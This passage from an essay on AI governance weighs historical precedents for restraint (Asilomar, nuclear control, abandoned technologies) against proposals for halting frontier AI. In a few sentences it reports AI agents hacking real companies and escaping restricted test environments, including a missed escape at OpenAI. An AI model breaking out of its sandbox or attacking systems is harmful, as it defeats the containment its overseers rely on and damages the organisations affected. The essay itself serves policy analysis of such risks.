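*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for MIRI, compared the biologists' problem with that of preventing harm from AI. Both involved new and complicated risks, with no safe way to learn from serious mistakes. But the biologists were worried about experiments they could already do, while people concerned about AI were mostly preparing for dangers at least fifteen years away. Leading biologists had also raised the alarm themselves, which AI researchers rarely did when Grace was writing.

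Both differences have narrowed. AI agents have broken into real companies' systems, and employees of the leading laboratories have asked for a way to slow development. The case of AI therefore resembles Asilomar more closely than it did when Grace wrote, at least for the dangers of existing AI.

Asilomar is less useful as evidence that precautions would work in an emergency, because the feared dangers were probably close to non-existent. Grace adds that the weakened bacteria meant to die outside the laboratory were hardier than their designers thought.

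To show why this matters, she imagines a dangerous organism that escapes from a laboratory about once a month until better precautions halve the rate. If the organism causes brief stomach aches, the precautions prevent half the harm, but if a single escape would destroy civilization, they delay the disaster by only about a month. Likewise, halving the number of AI agents that escape their restricted environments would be a real improvement if each escape led to a repairable hack, but nearly worthless if one escape were enough to cause a catastrophe.

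Some AI restraints could end the way the strictest rules on recombinant DNA did. A company can test whether its agents can break out of a particular environment, fix the flaws and test again. The test may miss something, as OpenAI discovered in September 2026, but the question is narrow enough for experiments to help answer it.

A halt that lasts until superintelligence is safe would be closer to the moratorium on heritable editing. Nobody can fully test how a superintelligent system would behave without building one, and evidence from weaker models may not apply. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their restrictions, including that researchers have spent years successfully solving related problems and that experts agree on how to make superintelligence safe. They think this could take decades. People who disagree about the danger would probably also disagree about whether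 researchers had met these conditions.

It is unclear whether even the biologists could have kept up a halt that long. Grace points out that many of them wanted to continue their experiments, avoid regulation and protect the freedom of science. These motives were compatible with a moratorium of several months, but if the evidence had remained ambiguous for ten years, they might have outweighed a general feeling that the work was risky.

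### Objections to the comparisons and to restraint itself

Critics of the nuclear comparison say the two technologies are too different. As Hatz summarizes their case, nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital, develops quickly and comes mainly from private companies, and people disagree more about its risks.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the policy would not work for AI. Many scholars have considered the IAEA as a model for governing AI and found that its methods suit physical material better than software, which is useful to know before designing a similar body. The history also shows that governments once seriously discussed giving an international body control of a dangerous technology, so similar proposals for AI are not necessarily absurd.

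This is a good argument for studying nuclear history but a weaker one for relying on it. If similarities provide models and differences provide warnings, almost any comparison will seem useful, and a policymaker still has to know which differences matter. Hatz acknowledges that past events can't be rerun with one condition changed, and that AI may develop so quickly that a different part of nuclear history becomes the most relevant before researchers have finished studying the first.

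Vermeer's comparison has a similar difficulty. He classifies genetic engineering as a technology without dual uses, on the grounds that he is describing policy at the time of Asilomar. But Asilomar could succeed partly because its organizers did not try to solve the military problem. AI negotiators could also leave out military uses, but those are one of the main reasons governments want the technology.

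Matthijs Maas argues more broadly that restraint is possible. He has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. The cases include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, and Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Many people had thought some of these technologies were inevitable.

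High cost or weak demand may explain why many of these technologies were abandoned. The nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, was costly as well as dangerous. Maas accepts that motives are often mixed and hard to establish, but argues that fear of harm, treaty commitments or public pressure did matter in a few cases. His list is therefore good evidence that people don't always build whatever they can, but much weaker evidence that they will give up something profitable because it is dangerous. He also notes that restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain development path with no profitable products along the way. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each improvement as they make it.

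Other critics think that restraint would do more harm than the technology. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed treaty would delay beneficial uses of AI, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and hurt investors. They also concede that it would give governments new powers to monitor computers and researchers, which an authoritarian government could abuse. They answer that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom.

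A 2023 statement organized by Mozilla favoured openness and broad access as the way to reduce harm from AI. Vermeer objects that its supporters need to explain how openness would deal with competitors who do not share their values. Openness lets more people find faults in a model, but nobody can recall published weights if the faults turn out to be dangerous.

The earlier cases don't show whether a long halt's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Caution over recombinant DNA delayed research by two or three years at most, while a halt on frontier AI might last for decades. Whether such a halt is justified depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the treaty they propose. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome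 at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 10,000 could accept much of their reasoning and still reject the treaty.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a halt with three alternatives: an American government project to reach superintelligence first, continued light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI. Barnett and Scher rate the halt as having the lowest risk of loss of control of AI, of war and of misuse, although two alternatives tie with it on misuse. They admit that a halt would be difficult to implement and would not be a complete strategy. The ratings are their own judgements. They work for the institute behind the draft treaty, so the two reports are not independent support for a halt.

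Barnett's later paper proposes a more modest step, preserving the ability to stop without deciding to stop now. Governments would track chips, limit the spread of chip-making equipment, develop ways to monitor data centres and require companies to report dangerous capabilities. He thinks they should act early because nobody knows where the point of no return is. People who oppose a halt could support some of these measures, especially reporting and protection against theft. But chip tracking would also help a government control who may use AI, and export limits could convince China that the United States wants to preserve its lead.
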